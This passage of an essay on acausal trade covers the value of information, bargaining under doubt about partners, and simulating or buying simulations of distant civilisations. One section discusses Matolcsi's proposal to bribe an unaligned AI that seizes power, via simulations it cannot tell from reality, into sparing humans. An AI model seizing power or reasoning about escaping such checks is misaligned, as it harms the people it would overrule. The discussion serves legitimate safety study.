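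Information that isn't fully reliable can be worth much less. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the partner reciprocates. If p is 0.1, a positive result raises it to 0.5 and the agent gives. The test is then worth 0.72, not far below the 0.9 for perfect information. If p is 0.5, a negative result lowers it only to 0.1, where giving is still as good as not giving. The test can't improve the agent's decision, so it is worth nothing.

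### Good's theorem

The value of information was never negative in these examples. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved this more generally. Under certain assumptions, learning something for free before acting never lowers an agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) identifies another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

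Let A stand for the available acts, E for the possible answers to a question, P(E) for the probability of each answer, and EU for expected utility. Good's result is that

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E).

The sums run over the answers, and each maximum is over the acts. On the left, the agent hears the answer and then picks the best act for it. On the right, it picks one act without hearing the answer. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that hears the answer can still pick the act it would have picked without it. The left side is larger if there is some chance that the answer will make a different act strictly better. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information.

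The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and will still do so after it learns the answer. It also assumes that the agent updates by conditionalisation, which means its new probability for anything is its old probability given what it has learned. Learning must use no resources, including time and attention. It must also change nothing that affects how well each act turns out, except the agent's own beliefs and choice.

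Good's argument concerns facts that the agent learns for certain, but a trader will rarely be certain of anything about its partner. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating. The assumption that learning changes nothing else is harder for a trader to satisfy. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the general conclusion because the proof's presuppositions fail in some cases.

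### How doubt shrinks a trade

In the simplest trade, the agent gives either a fixed amount or nothing. If agents can choose how much to give, doubt about a partner also makes them give less. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease".

Armstrong imagines agents in separate rooms who can never meet and may not know whether anyone is in the other rooms. Each can act only in its own room, but it can give up some of its own utility to increase another agent's. Suppose there are two rooms, and the sacrifice needed for each further bit of help starts near zero and grows. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, it must give up its own utility at a rate of x per unit to raise the other's further. If both agents are certain that the other exists, each gives up ½ to raise the other's utility by 1, so each has a net gain of ½.

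Suppose each agent thinks there is only a probability q that the other room is occupied. An extra unit of help costs x for certain, but the chance of a matching unit in return is only q, so each agent stops when x reaches q. Giving costs it q²/2 and it expects to receive q × q, so its expected gain is q²/2. If q falls from 1 to ½, the gain falls to a quarter, and if q falls to 0.1, to a hundredth. The gain falls this quickly because the partner is less likely to exist and, if it does, it gives less because it has the same doubts.

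This model also shows that information can be worth more to an agent if both agents have it. If only one agent learns whether the other exists, it avoids the cost of helping an agent that doesn't exist, which saves it q²(1 − q)/2 on average. If both learn this, each also knows that it can safely give the full amount, and the information is worth q(1 − q)/2 to each. When q is 0.1, the information is worth 0.045 to each agent if both have it, but only 0.0045 to an agent that has it alone.

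Treutlein finds a similar effect in a more general model, which treats ECL as a bargaining problem. Each agent knows its own values and has beliefs about how common other values are. The agents don't actually bargain, so they need a rule they can all arrive at independently. Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over having no deal. He suggests it could serve as a Schelling point because it follows from a few plausible principles.

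In one of his examples, there are two sets of values, and the utility that resources produce is proportional to their square root. As before, let s be the weight that an agent's beliefs give to agents with its own values. By Treutlein's formula, the gain from trade, as a proportion of what agents would get without it, is

√(s² + (1 − s)²) / s − 1.

He then considers logarithmic utility, where returns diminish faster, so the first resources that someone spends on a neglected value do a great deal of good. With a billion units of resources per agent, his formulas give the following results:

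| Weight on agents with the other values | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root utility, each agent gives 50% of its resources to the other values in the first case, 10% in the second and about 1% in the third. With logarithmic utility, it gives 50%, 25% and 10%, so the gains shrink much more slowly. The effect of doubt therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, which a trader would also have to know.

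Having rare values is less of a problem if everyone agrees about how rare they are. In another of Treutlein's examples with the same kind of diminishing returns, all agents believe that three-quarters of agents hold the first set of values and a quarter hold the second. Those with the common values gain about 23% from trade, and those with the rare values gain more than 50%. Agents with the common values assign a weight of 1/4 to the others, as in the second row of the table, where they gained only 5%. They gain more here because agents with the rare values know they are in the minority, so they expect to benefit more from trade and give more, whereas in the table both groups believe they are in the majority.

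Doubts about whether other agents engage in ECL at all may cancel out. In a large population, an agent's decision depends on the ratio of cooperators with different values to cooperators who share its values. If it learns that half of each group don't cooperate, the ratio stays the same and so does its decision. But if it learns that the problem is mainly among agents with different values, trade could stop being worthwhile, just as making consensium stopped being worthwhile when most of the agents who liked it were only weakly correlated with the one deciding.

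Traders who agree on everyone's values still have to decide whom to include in the deal. Treutlein describes three agents, two of whom can guarantee each other a utility of 5 by cooperating without the third. The Nash bargaining solution for all three gives those two only 4.33 each and the third 5.67, because they can help the third a lot and it can do little for them. The two would do better without the third, so a trader also has to predict which group its partners will choose to cooperate with.

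### Partners that respond to what one learns

Treutlein's agents commit once, and he assumes they never learn enough afterwards to change the compromise. The simple formula for the value of information allows for learning but treats p as a fixed fact about the partner. A partner that can predict the agent may also predict whether the agent will investigate, and may base its own choice on that prediction.

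Suppose p is 0.5, so that perfect information is worth 0.5 according to the formula. Suppose also that a fraction d of reciprocating partners refuse to deal with anyone who investigates them first. An agent that investigates can expect 4.5 × (1 − d), while one that gives without investigating can expect 4. If d is more than 1/9, investigating makes the agent worse off, even if it uses no resources. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the decision to investigate changes what the partner does.

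The partner may also be trying to learn about the agent. Treutlein argues that the agent then can't work out how its partner would respond to each of its choices before making any choices. The partner's response may depend on how the agent has committed itself to respond to the partner, so the agent has to make some choices while it is forming its beliefs. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, saw a close connection between this problem and some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

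## Finding out about agents one can never observe

An agent can't ask or watch a distant partner to find out whether it reciprocates, so any evidence has to come from something the agent can examine locally. Many writers on acausal trade assume that the agent would use simulation.

### What goes into a simulation and what comes out

A simulator that wants to find out a partner's values has to start from things it knows or can guess, such as the laws of physics and the conditions on a young planet, and compute forward until the inhabitants make the choices it cares about. *Our Reality*, a forum post, describes a superintelligent AI that does this on a vast scale. Each run begins with biological life and ends with whatever superintelligence that life builds. The AI begins with biology because far fewer kinds of mind could evolve than could exist as superintelligences. The runs give the AI an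 idea of which superintelligences are common.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the dialogue *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, thinks a trader would want to simulate the period just before lock-in. Lock-in is the point after which a civilisation can permanently bind itself to its values and deals. The simulation would show who holds power once the civilisation has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. It would also show what those people or AIs value and whether they want to trade acausally. That covers most of what Alice needed to know about Bob, but not how strongly his choices correlate with hers.

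If the simulator stops long before a civilisation locks in its values, those values may still change. After lock-in, they could hold for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. A trader could then learn a civilisation's values once and rely on them. Running the simulation for much longer would add little and use far more computing power, because the simulator would have to reproduce the thinking of superintelligent minds. But this argument shows only that lock-in would be possible. A civilisation might choose not to lock in its values, and what the trader had learned would then go out of date.

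A participant in another forum discussion wondered whether this period matters so much. If most of what a trader needs to know about a species follows from its biology, the trader should simulate many evolutionary histories and leave out the politics. But the participant also suggested that the history of a technological society may be so hard to extrapolate that a simulator has to run all of it to find out where the society's values settle. How much history to simulate probably depends on what the trader wants to know, since biology might show whether a species cares about its young but not which faction ends up controlling its AI.

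The simulated agents also have to behave as real ones would, which limits how much the simulator can simplify. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulator will save computing power by faking most cosmic detail and human history, and perhaps by leaving many apparent people without consciousness. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers how convincing such a simulation would have to be. He imagines that humanity survives the development of superintelligent AI and later simulates societies that are about to build AGI. If an AI seizes power in one of these simulations and leaves the simulated humans unharmed, the simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe. A real AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to spare the real humans.

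For this to work, the simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world and has not yet built anything much cleverer. If the AI began colonising space, the simulators would have to compute a much larger world. If it built smarter successors, they might see through the deception. Convincing results are therefore easiest to get in roughly the period that interests Davidson. In the worst case, Matolcsi suggests, the simulators could let life evolve on a real planet under fake stars and monitor it with tiny robots.

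A simulator may also create people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer it to use unconscious stand-ins or willing actors, and otherwise to make sure that everyone it creates ends up glad to exist. He expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the payments. This is plausible if each payment is 10 planets, but nobody would simulate a civilisation just to decide whether to make something that takes as few resources as Alice's QR code.

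### Estimating shares from a sample

Nobody could simulate every civilisation in a multiverse, as a commenter on Davidson's dialogue points out. A trader can only run a sample of simulations and estimate what share of civilisations want diamonds, for example, or reciprocate. If the true share is f and the trader runs n independent simulations, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

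√(f(1 − f) / n).

The middle column below applies this to a true share of 10%. The last column shows how common a value must be to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

| Simulations | Standard error | Share needed to turn up at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percentage points | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 percentage points | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 percentage points | 0.0003% |

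Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many simulations, but a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a gift is worthwhile if more than 5% of recipients reciprocate, and 10% really do. With 100 simulations, there is about a 6% chance that five or fewer recipients reciprocate and the trader wrongly decides against the gift. With 400, the chance of a mistake is below one in a thousand, so more simulations would be very unlikely to change the decision. If the true share were 5.2%, the trader would need tens of thousands of simulations to distinguish it from 5%, but a mistake would do little harm because giving and not giving would be almost equally good.

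Rare values are more of a problem. If one civilisation in a million wants a particular good, a sample of 10,000 civilisations has only about a 1% chance of including one that wants it. A trader could easily miss a few agents who badly want something that takes few resources to provide.

Extra simulations also can't correct a mistake in the starting assumptions. If the simulator misunderstands how life begins in a way that makes reciprocators seem twice as common as they are, a million runs will produce a precise estimate that is twice the true share. Every civilisation has one example that doesn't depend on such assumptions, namely itself. A civilisation is nine times as likely to find that its members value music if 90% of civilisations value music as if 10% do. Finding this is therefore evidence that the value is common, but a single case can't support a precise estimate.

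Even a perfect estimate of the share doesn't tell the trader which partners reciprocate. To learn that, it has to simulate the partners themselves.

### Free-riders

The commenter on Davidson's dialogue worried that sampling would encourage free-riding. If traders base what they give on averages, a civilisation that none of them has simulated can benefit without giving anything back. If enough civilisations try this, trade may break down. ECL removes the temptation for agents whose choices are strongly correlated, but the problem remains for traders who rely on predicting one another.

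Davidson replies that if every civilisation simulates a million others, then each should have about a million others simulating it. A larger multiverse contains more simulators as well as more civilisations to simulate. Each civilisation could then give only to those it has simulated and seen giving to the ones they simulate. A free-rider would lose about a million gifts. Davidson thinks this arrangement would be stable but leaves open whether civilisations could reach it.

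The checking could take a lot of computation. To see whether civilisation B rewards those it simulates, civilisation A may have to run B's million simulations inside its own simulation of B. Doing this for a million partners takes 10¹² inner simulations. If B's decisions depend on the same kind of check, the next layer takes 10¹⁸. Davidson suggests that A can shorten the process by inserting its own universe into the simulations that the simulated B runs and seeing how B treats A. In a separate discussion, another commenter proposed that a simulator could avoid nesting simulations by filling in the inner results from other simulations it has run.

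Some free-riding might still remain. A civilisation could save computing power by giving to everyone without simulating anyone, and partners who checked only whether it gave would reward it. But if every civilisation skipped the simulations, none would notice if another gave nothing.

Davidson's figure of a million is also only an average, and it depends on the assumption that traders simulate each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is. If nobody thinks to simulate a certain kind, its members will receive nothing, however generous they are.

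### The cost of picking out one partner

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar difficulty in the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal. He objected that if the surviving humans wanted to pay the AI that took over in one particular lost world, they would struggle to work out which AI that was. Its goal might be to make paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something else, and they would have to divide their payment among all the possibilities.

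The size of this problem can be expressed in bits. An agent with k bits of uncertainty faces 2ᵏ equally likely candidates, so every extra bit halves what each one gets. If the survivors have a billion planets to give away, the result is:

| Bits of uncertainty | Candidates | Planets for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 977,000 |
| 20 | about a million | about 950 |
| 30 | about a billion | 0.93 |
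| 75 | about 4 × 10²² | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

If each AI wants 10 planets in return for sparing humanity, the trade can still work when the survivors have up to about 26 bits of uncertainty. Soares used 75 bits as a benchmark because, with that much uncertainty, even giving up a whole universe wouldn't be enough to get one star in return.

He also argued that the survivors couldn't avoid the problem by sharing most of their history with the people they wanted to save. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches where events turn out differently. People in a branch that split off just before the disaster would know almost exactly which AI to pay, but nearly all of them would be dead too. Branches that split off long ago would include more survivors, but they would have a huge number of lost worlds to consider.

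A commenter called avturchin answered that a wrong model of our world is an accurate model of someone else's. Suppose there are four groups of survivors and four lost worlds, and nobody knows which world is which. Each group divides 10 planets equally among the four worlds, so each world gets 2.5 planets from each group and 10 altogether. The total is the same with 2ᵏ groups and 2ᵏ lost worlds. Avturchin concluded that, to a first approximation, the survivors can ignore the number of branches and consider only how often humanity succeeds. He guessed that this happens about 10% of the time, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested giving 10 planets for each one saved.

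This answer assumes that the survivors' list of candidates matches the AIs that really exist. If the list includes about a million imaginary AIs for every real one, the real ones get about a millionth of the payments. An AI that would have received 10 planets receives about a hundred-thousandth of one. The payment therefore shrinks with the number of imaginary candidates that the survivors can't rule out, and the number of real ones doesn't matter as long as there are enough survivors to pay them.

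Matolcsi argues that the simulators can run a simulation, find out what the AI in it values and reward that AI, without having to guess what a particular AI wants. The real AI in a lost world may want something quite different, but it will still cooperate if it thinks it might be in a simulation. If sparing humanity means giving up 1 planet in the real world but gaining 10 in a simulation, an AI that wants as many planets as possible should cooperate whenever it thinks its chance of being in a simulation is more than 1 in 11.

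After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that the simulators' guesses needn't be more spread out than reality in any relevant sense. He added that the simulators might not need to guess at all, because they could wait until a real species in their own part of the universe was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that as their sample. But such neighbours might not exist, and hiding from them might take the simulators a lot of resources.

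Another commenter, dxu, argued that most of the histories the simulators imagined would never happen anywhere, so an AI that understood physics well enough could tell that its own world was probably not one of theirs. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool and that the simulators' buying power would fall sharply if they couldn't fool it. He still thought using real neighbours would avoid the problem.

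A trader therefore has the most trouble matching its side of a deal to a real agent when it wants one particular partner, unless that partner has made itself easy to predict. Matching is easier for a trader that will deal with any agent in a representative sample, but that trader still needs a way to make the sample representative.

### Reasoning instead of simulating

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when such cooperation is possible, prefers not to look for particular partners. In *Acausal normalcy*, he criticises a familiar story in which two civilisations negotiate by simulating each other. One cares about animal welfare and the other about beautiful paperclips. The first simulates the second, which is simulating the first, and so on, until they somehow agree that each will make some of what the other wants.

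Critch argues that this endless nesting wastes computing power, and that the civilisations would do better to write out arguments or proofs about each other. Barasz and colleagues used Löb's theorem for this purpose, but Critch prefers a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "both civilisations keep the agreement", and let □x mean "x is provable". Suppose that both civilisations keep the agreement if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols, this policy is □(□x → x) → x, and x follows from it in six lines:

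1. x → (□x → x). This is true in ordinary logic, whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, anyone who has a proof of x can turn it into a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the policy.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4, so line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The civilisations can complete this proof without simulating each other, so it can replace the endless nesting. But each must already know that the other follows the policy in line 3. Neither can deduce this by logic, so they need some other way to find out what their partners are like.

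Critch next suggests a way to reduce how much civilisations need to find out about each other. He thinks a civilisation should ask what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value, and produce that, because many partners would then reward it simultaneously. Civilisations can also influence which norms others adopt, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. A civilisation would discover these norms by reasoning about what beings who reflect on how to behave could broadly agree on. Critch thinks humanity has long been doing a very approximate version of this in moral philosophy.

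Critch's main example is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing them without the consent of whoever is on the other side. The boundary might be a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. The same norm says that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and that civilisations elsewhere should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Critch expects many civilisations to accept norms like these, but he leaves the detailed argument for later.

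A civilisation that relies on reasoning doesn't have to locate a particular partner and can begin without powerful computers, but it is harder for it to know whether its conclusions are right than if it ran simulations. Its philosophers might agree because they share a biology and a history, while a simulation might at least reveal a species that sees nothing wrong with crossing boundaries. One commenter suggested that most members of the acausal economy might be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, which would make its norms even harder to work out. Another accepted that most of the information might come from reasoning but still expected some simulations to be worth running, since both methods probably have diminishing returns.

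The word "most" also has to be defined carefully, because a trader is interested only in civilisations that might cooperate. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* proposes counting only those that honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, which would exclude any that try to exploit the others. It adds that civilisations that tend to cooperate might also tend to have particular values. Some norms might then be common among civilisations in general but not among those that cooperate.

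Critch's method works best for goods with very broad appeal, like consensium. It would be much less useful for finding out that a particular group wants diamonds or discovering the recipe for Bostrom's cookie.

### What a simulated mind can teach

Simulation would be much more useful if a trader could create a distant expert on its own computer and ask it questions. A participant in a forum discussion of "acausal communication" objected that this can't produce new information about the world, because the trader has to decide which expert to create. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that species on distant planets like music. If it creates minds to match this belief, half of them will like music, so it will learn nothing about distant planets. If it creates some other mixture, the answers will mislead it.

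Mathematical facts are different, because they don't depend on which world the expert comes from. But suppose the trader wants the millionth digit of pi and simulates a mathematician to find it. If the mathematician calculates the digit, the trader's computer has to run that calculation along with the rest of the mathematician's thinking, which takes at least as much computing power as working out the digit directly. If the mathematician already knows the digit, the trader must have included it in the simulation. The mathematician might invent a faster method, but then the method comes from the trader's own simulation and not from a distant world.

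Another participant replied that an agent can reduce its uncertainty just by thinking, and that running a simulation can be part of that thinking. This seems right, and it explains how simulating a civilisation can be informative. An agent may know the laws of physics and the conditions on a young planet without knowing what kind of society would result. By running a simulation, it can learn whether such planets usually produce species that like music, but not how many such planets exist.

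### Light from places one cannot reach

Some facts about distant places require observation, and in one forum scenario agents can observe a little. Several factions on Earth can't agree what to do with the rest of the universe, so they divide it up and send out probes, each committed to one faction's values. When the probes arrive, they build enormous computers and simulate one another. They also study light from regions that other probes have gone to settle. Because space is expanding, a probe can receive light that left such a region long ago even though nothing the probe sends can ever reach that region.

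The light might show that a region is rich in something a particular faction wants. Suppose one probe wants to build near a certain type of star, but most of those stars are in a second probe's region, and the first probe's region would suit the second better. They can't swap places, but each can use its own region the way the other wants. In the scenario, each does this only if its simulations suggest that the other is sufficiently likely to do the same.

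The person who proposed the scenario acknowledged that its setup favours acausal trade. The probes come from the same planet and know one another's original values, so they avoid most of the work of identifying a partner. Each probe still has to predict what the other decides after arriving, because the old light can't show this. Agents in separate universes would have to make that prediction without any light from each other or any shared history to help them work out whom to simulate.

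## Information produced for another purpose

A trader that wants to know about distant civilisations may not have to run the simulations itself, because someone nearby may already have run suitable ones for other reasons. In *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, Davidson argues that if our world is a simulation, acausal traders are using what it reveals, whatever its owner built it for. The argument has four steps:

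1. A simulation of a world like ours shows who ends up in power, what they value and whether they trade, even if its owner runs it for entertainment or to study alternative histories.
2. Acausal traders want this information.
3. The owner will therefore sell it to them.
4. Traders who can buy it will run fewer simulations of their own.

One reader asked how anyone could buy information from another universe, where nobody can respond. The reply was that the buyer buys it from a neighbour who runs different simulations, in an ordinary sale, and then uses it for acausal trade. For example, the buyer might learn from the neighbour's simulations that civilisations like ours often want diamonds, and then make diamonds in the hope that distant civilisations reciprocate.

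People often produce useful information while pursuing another goal. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) noted that an entrepreneur learns about demand and production in her field by running her business, while outsiders can learn about them only with special effort. Such information may not reach the people who could use it.

### From having information to selling it

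A commenter on Davidson's dialogue called the selling step weak, because people produce information relevant to others far more often than they sell it. A bus driver knows which streets flood first, and a builder planning a basement would like to know, but drivers rarely sell builders this information. Finding a buyer and agreeing on a price takes effort, and most such information isn't worth that effort.

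How much a trader will offer for another simulation depends on how much it adds to what the trader already knows. If a thousand neighbours have run similar simulations, the next one may add too little to justify the effort of selling it. This holds even if, as Davidson could reply, a trader deciding what to do with whole galaxies has more at stake than a builder.

The information might also come too late to be useful. Simulations for entertainment could happen late in the universe's history, when the region that anyone can still affect is too small for trade to matter much. Traders might also have locked in their deals by then. No policy can help a trader that has nothing left to give, but lock-in seems less serious, because a trader could commit to a flexible policy, such as giving to whatever kinds of civilisation later evidence shows to reciprocate.

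Another commenter agreed with most of the argument but thought the buyers might want the information for ordinary bargaining. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations would produce 4 and 2 units of value alone but 10 together. They could divide the 10 by Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across every order in which they could join. The stronger civilisation adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets 6. The weaker one adds 2 or 6, so it gets 4. To find out what each would have produced alone, they may need to simulate histories in which they never met, once they have merged. Those simulations would contain the same facts about power and values, but they would be used for a deal between parties who can talk to each other.

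The most basic doubt is whether any acausal traders exist to trade for the information. One commenter argued that nobody can be very sure they do without a decision theory free of serious flaws. Davidson, who isn't "very sure" either, replied that people can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He added that only some powerful agents need to follow a theory that supports trade, and that EDT and UDT appear to support it, as does even CDT through simulation. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because decision theorists had worked for half a century before anyone thought updatelessness worth investigating.

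The same commenter observed that whoever is simulating us might not follow a theory that recommends acausal trade. This matters less here than it would if a trader ran the simulation itself, because an owner who sells by-product information only has to want what the buyer offers.

### The best of ten runs

Even if the information reaches a trader in time, it may be misleading. A commenter suggested that an owner might rerun an event ten times and use the most entertaining result. Suppose a coup happens in 10% of runs, and the owner keeps a run with a coup whenever any of the ten has one. The chance that none has a coup is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of the kept runs will contain one. A buyer who treats them as a random sample will think coups are more than six times as common as they are.

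The error can spread to facts that have no entertainment value. Suppose 20% of civilisations that have had a coup reciprocate, compared with 50% of those that haven't. The true average is 47%, but the average in the owner's records is 30%. If a gift is worthwhile when more than 40% of recipients reciprocate, a buyer who relies on the records will wrongly decide not to give.

A buyer who knows the selection rule can correct for it. Epidemiologists solve the same problem when they mix samples from several people and test the mixture once, which gives a positive result if anyone in the group is infected. *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance* gives the formula for recovering the share of infected people. If s is the share of positive tests and N the number of people in each group, the estimate is

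1 − (1 − s)^(1/N).

With s = 0.65 and N = 10, this comes to 0.10, the true chance of a coup.

Selected records can be more informative than random ones. If a coup has a 10% chance, a hundred random runs estimate that chance with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A hundred best-of-ten records, corrected for the selection, give a standard error of about 1.2 points, the same as about 600 random runs. The gain comes from the records without a coup, because the buyer can infer from each one that none of the ten runs had a coup.

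For common events, selection destroys information instead. *Estimating viral prevalence with data fusion for adaptive two‐phase pooled sampling* gives the example of testing samples in groups of ten when half the population is infected. About 99.9% of tests are then positive, so the results can't distinguish a rate of 50% from anything higher. Likewise, if half of all runs have a coup, there is about a 91% chance that all hundred records will contain one, in which case the formula will estimate the chance of a coup as 100%. For this event, the hundred records provide only about as much information as ten random runs.

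The owner might instead select on a quantity, such as the number of people who march on the capital. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked when the highest of several measurements tells an evaluator more than a random one, if the evaluator knows how many there were. The answer depends on how the random variation is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, the highest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, which a buyer can subtract. Its spread is 0.59 times that of a random measurement, so it is more informative. If the variation follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are more common, the spread is 1.24 times that of a random measurement, so the highest measurement is less informative.

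All these corrections require the buyer to know how many runs the owner made. If 65% of the records contain a coup, the true chance could be almost anything:

| Runs for each record | True chance of a coup if 65% of records have one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

More records from the same owner will only make the 65% figure more precise, so they won't settle the matter. In an earlier version of their paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about the number of measurements tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected measurement can still be better than a random one.

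A buyer who doesn't know the rule may be able to discover it by running simulations itself. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, developed a similar method for scientific journals, which tend to publish striking results. They compared published experiments in economics and psychology with later attempts to repeat them, and estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

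To apply the method to simulations, suppose an owner runs 1,000 histories, each with a 10% chance of a coup, and decides separately whether to keep each one. It keeps all 100 with a coup and 90 of the other 900, for 190 records. The buyer reruns each record once from its starting conditions. About 90 of the 100 with a coup now have none, and about 9 of the 90 without a coup now have one. Without selection, these two kinds of switch would be equally common. The ratio of 90 to 9 shows that the owner was ten times as likely to keep a run with a coup as one without.

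In this example, the reruns alone would reveal the 10% chance. The comparison is more useful when some planets are more prone to coups than others, because the owner's records, and therefore the reruns, include too many coup-prone planets. Once the buyer has estimated the rule from a modest number of reruns, it can apply that rule to thousands of other records. But the buyer needs the starting conditions and enough computing power to use them, and the owner's choice must depend only on what happened in the original run.

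The simplest remedy is for the owner to keep all ten runs. A tally of outcomes would be enough to estimate how often coups happen, and would take almost no storage. Social scientists have a reason to keep one, because they need to know how common each outcome was. They might choose unusual starting conditions to test a theory, but they would probably record them. An entertainer has less reason to keep a tally or record starting conditions, and might also change events halfway through to improve the story. Correcting for discarded runs would not remove the effects of such changes.

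### What a buyer would pay

A buyer will pay less for information that overlaps with what it already knows. When a partner had a 10% chance of reciprocating, perfect information was worth 0.9 and the 90% reliable test 0.72, so a trader that has already used the test will gain only 0.18 on average from perfect information. In *The Design and Price of Information*, Bergemann et al. (2018) find that when buyers differ in what they already know, a seller profits most by offering a menu of data products, which always includes a fully informative one. The owner of a simulation might offer all its runs at one price and a summary at a lower one.

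The cost of making one's own simulations also limits the price. Suppose a trader wants to estimate how common coups are as accurately as 1,000 random runs would allow, and each run costs it 1 unit. If it buys the hundred best-of-ten records and knows the selection rule, it has the equivalent of about 600 runs and needs only about 400 of its own, so it will pay up to about 600 units for the records. If it doesn't know the rule, it may pay almost nothing, and Davidson's claim that traders would run fewer simulations of their own becomes much weaker.

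The seller will often get much less than the information is worth, because buyers can copy and resell it. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) models one seller and two buyers, and each buyer values the information at 1. Any two of them meet at random times to bargain and split the gains from a deal equally. If nobody can resell, each buyer pays ½ and the seller earns 1.

Resale changes this as soon as one buyer has the information, because the other buyer then has two possible suppliers. A supplier who fails to agree a price may lose the sale to its rival, but the buyer loses only a little time by waiting. If λ is the rate at which each pair meets and r is the rate at which they discount the future, the price works out at

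1 / (2 + λ/r).

When λ is 100 times r, this is about 0.01. If both buyers expect they can wait for the low price, neither will pay much to be first, and the seller earns almost nothing from either.

The seller can do better by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has bought. The designated first buyer then has no cheaper option and pays ½, and the price then collapses. Ali and colleagues also describe an arrangement that restores the seller's full income. The seller takes about ½ from one buyer in advance, then sells the information to the other for about ½. The buyer who prepaid gets the information last, for almost nothing more. That buyer agrees to prepay because otherwise its rival could do so, leaving it to buy first at the full price. In an earlier version, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) suggested that a seller might do something similar by dividing the information into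 complementary pieces and charging for each.

The model leaves out any harm that one buyer suffers when another becomes informed. Traders competing to supply the same distant agent, as Alice's suppliers did with her QR code, might suffer such harm, which would give a buyer a reason not to resell. The secret could still be hard to keep because, as Arrow pointed out, using information productively reveals at least part of it. If a trader suddenly converts a galaxy into diamonds, its neighbours can guess what it has learned without buying the information.

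A low price does limited damage to Davidson's argument, because the simulation is run for entertainment and its owner doesn't have to recover the cost from traders. Resale at almost no charge would also spread the information to more traders. But the owner might not bother to make even the first sale. A low price would be a bigger problem for a firm that ran simulations only to sell what it learned, since it would have to recover the whole cost from its first buyer or from advance payments.

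As Arrow pointed out, buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. He suggested that they might go by the average past value of that kind of information. Suppose half of all sets of records come with a reliable account of the runs the owner discarded and are worth 600 to a trader, while the other half come with none and are worth nothing. A trader who can't tell them apart will pay at most 300 for either. Owners of good records will still sell, because they have already made them and copying them takes almost no resources. But keeping an account of the discarded runs won't raise the price they get, so they have no financial reason to keep one, which makes the selection problem worse.

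Buyers could partly solve this by rerunning a few records to check them, or by having a program inspect the whole set, report only whether to buy, and then delete everything else it learned. But a buyer would still learn something from that report before paying. If it had told the program to buy only records in which reciprocators are common, it would learn from a decision to buy that they are common.

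### Whether we live in such a simulation

Davidson's conclusion is conditional, so it gives us no reason to think we are in a simulation. It might even imply there are fewer simulations. Suppose an entertainer makes 1,000 runs to produce its hundred records, and a trader would otherwise make 1,000 runs of its own. If the trader buys the records and makes only 400 of its own, the total falls from 2,000 to 1,400. Income from sales could encourage entertainers to make more runs, but not many more if resale keeps the price near zero.

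The sale also makes it less likely that a simulated person lives in a simulation made for trade. The trader's share of the runs falls from half of 2,000 to 400 of 1,400, or about 29%. Traders learn from the other 71% but didn't commission them. This doesn't count against Davidson's argument, which is about how simulations are used, but someone who accepts that argument shouldn't conclude that the purpose of our world is trade.

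Living through dramatic events also doesn't show that we are in an entertainer's simulation. If the owner runs ten histories and keeps a record of only the most exciting, the other nine still happened. If a coup occurs in 10% of all runs and every run has the same population, 10% of the inhabitants live through one, even though coups are more common in the records the owner keeps. Coups would be more common in the inhabitants' experience too if the owner chose starting conditions that make them likely or intervened to cause them.

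Someone who assumes they are in such a simulation can still estimate how likely traders are to see their history. With ten runs for each record, the owner keeps about 65% of the runs with a coup and 4% of those without. The owner would therefore probably delete a century without a coup, though it might still be included in a tally.

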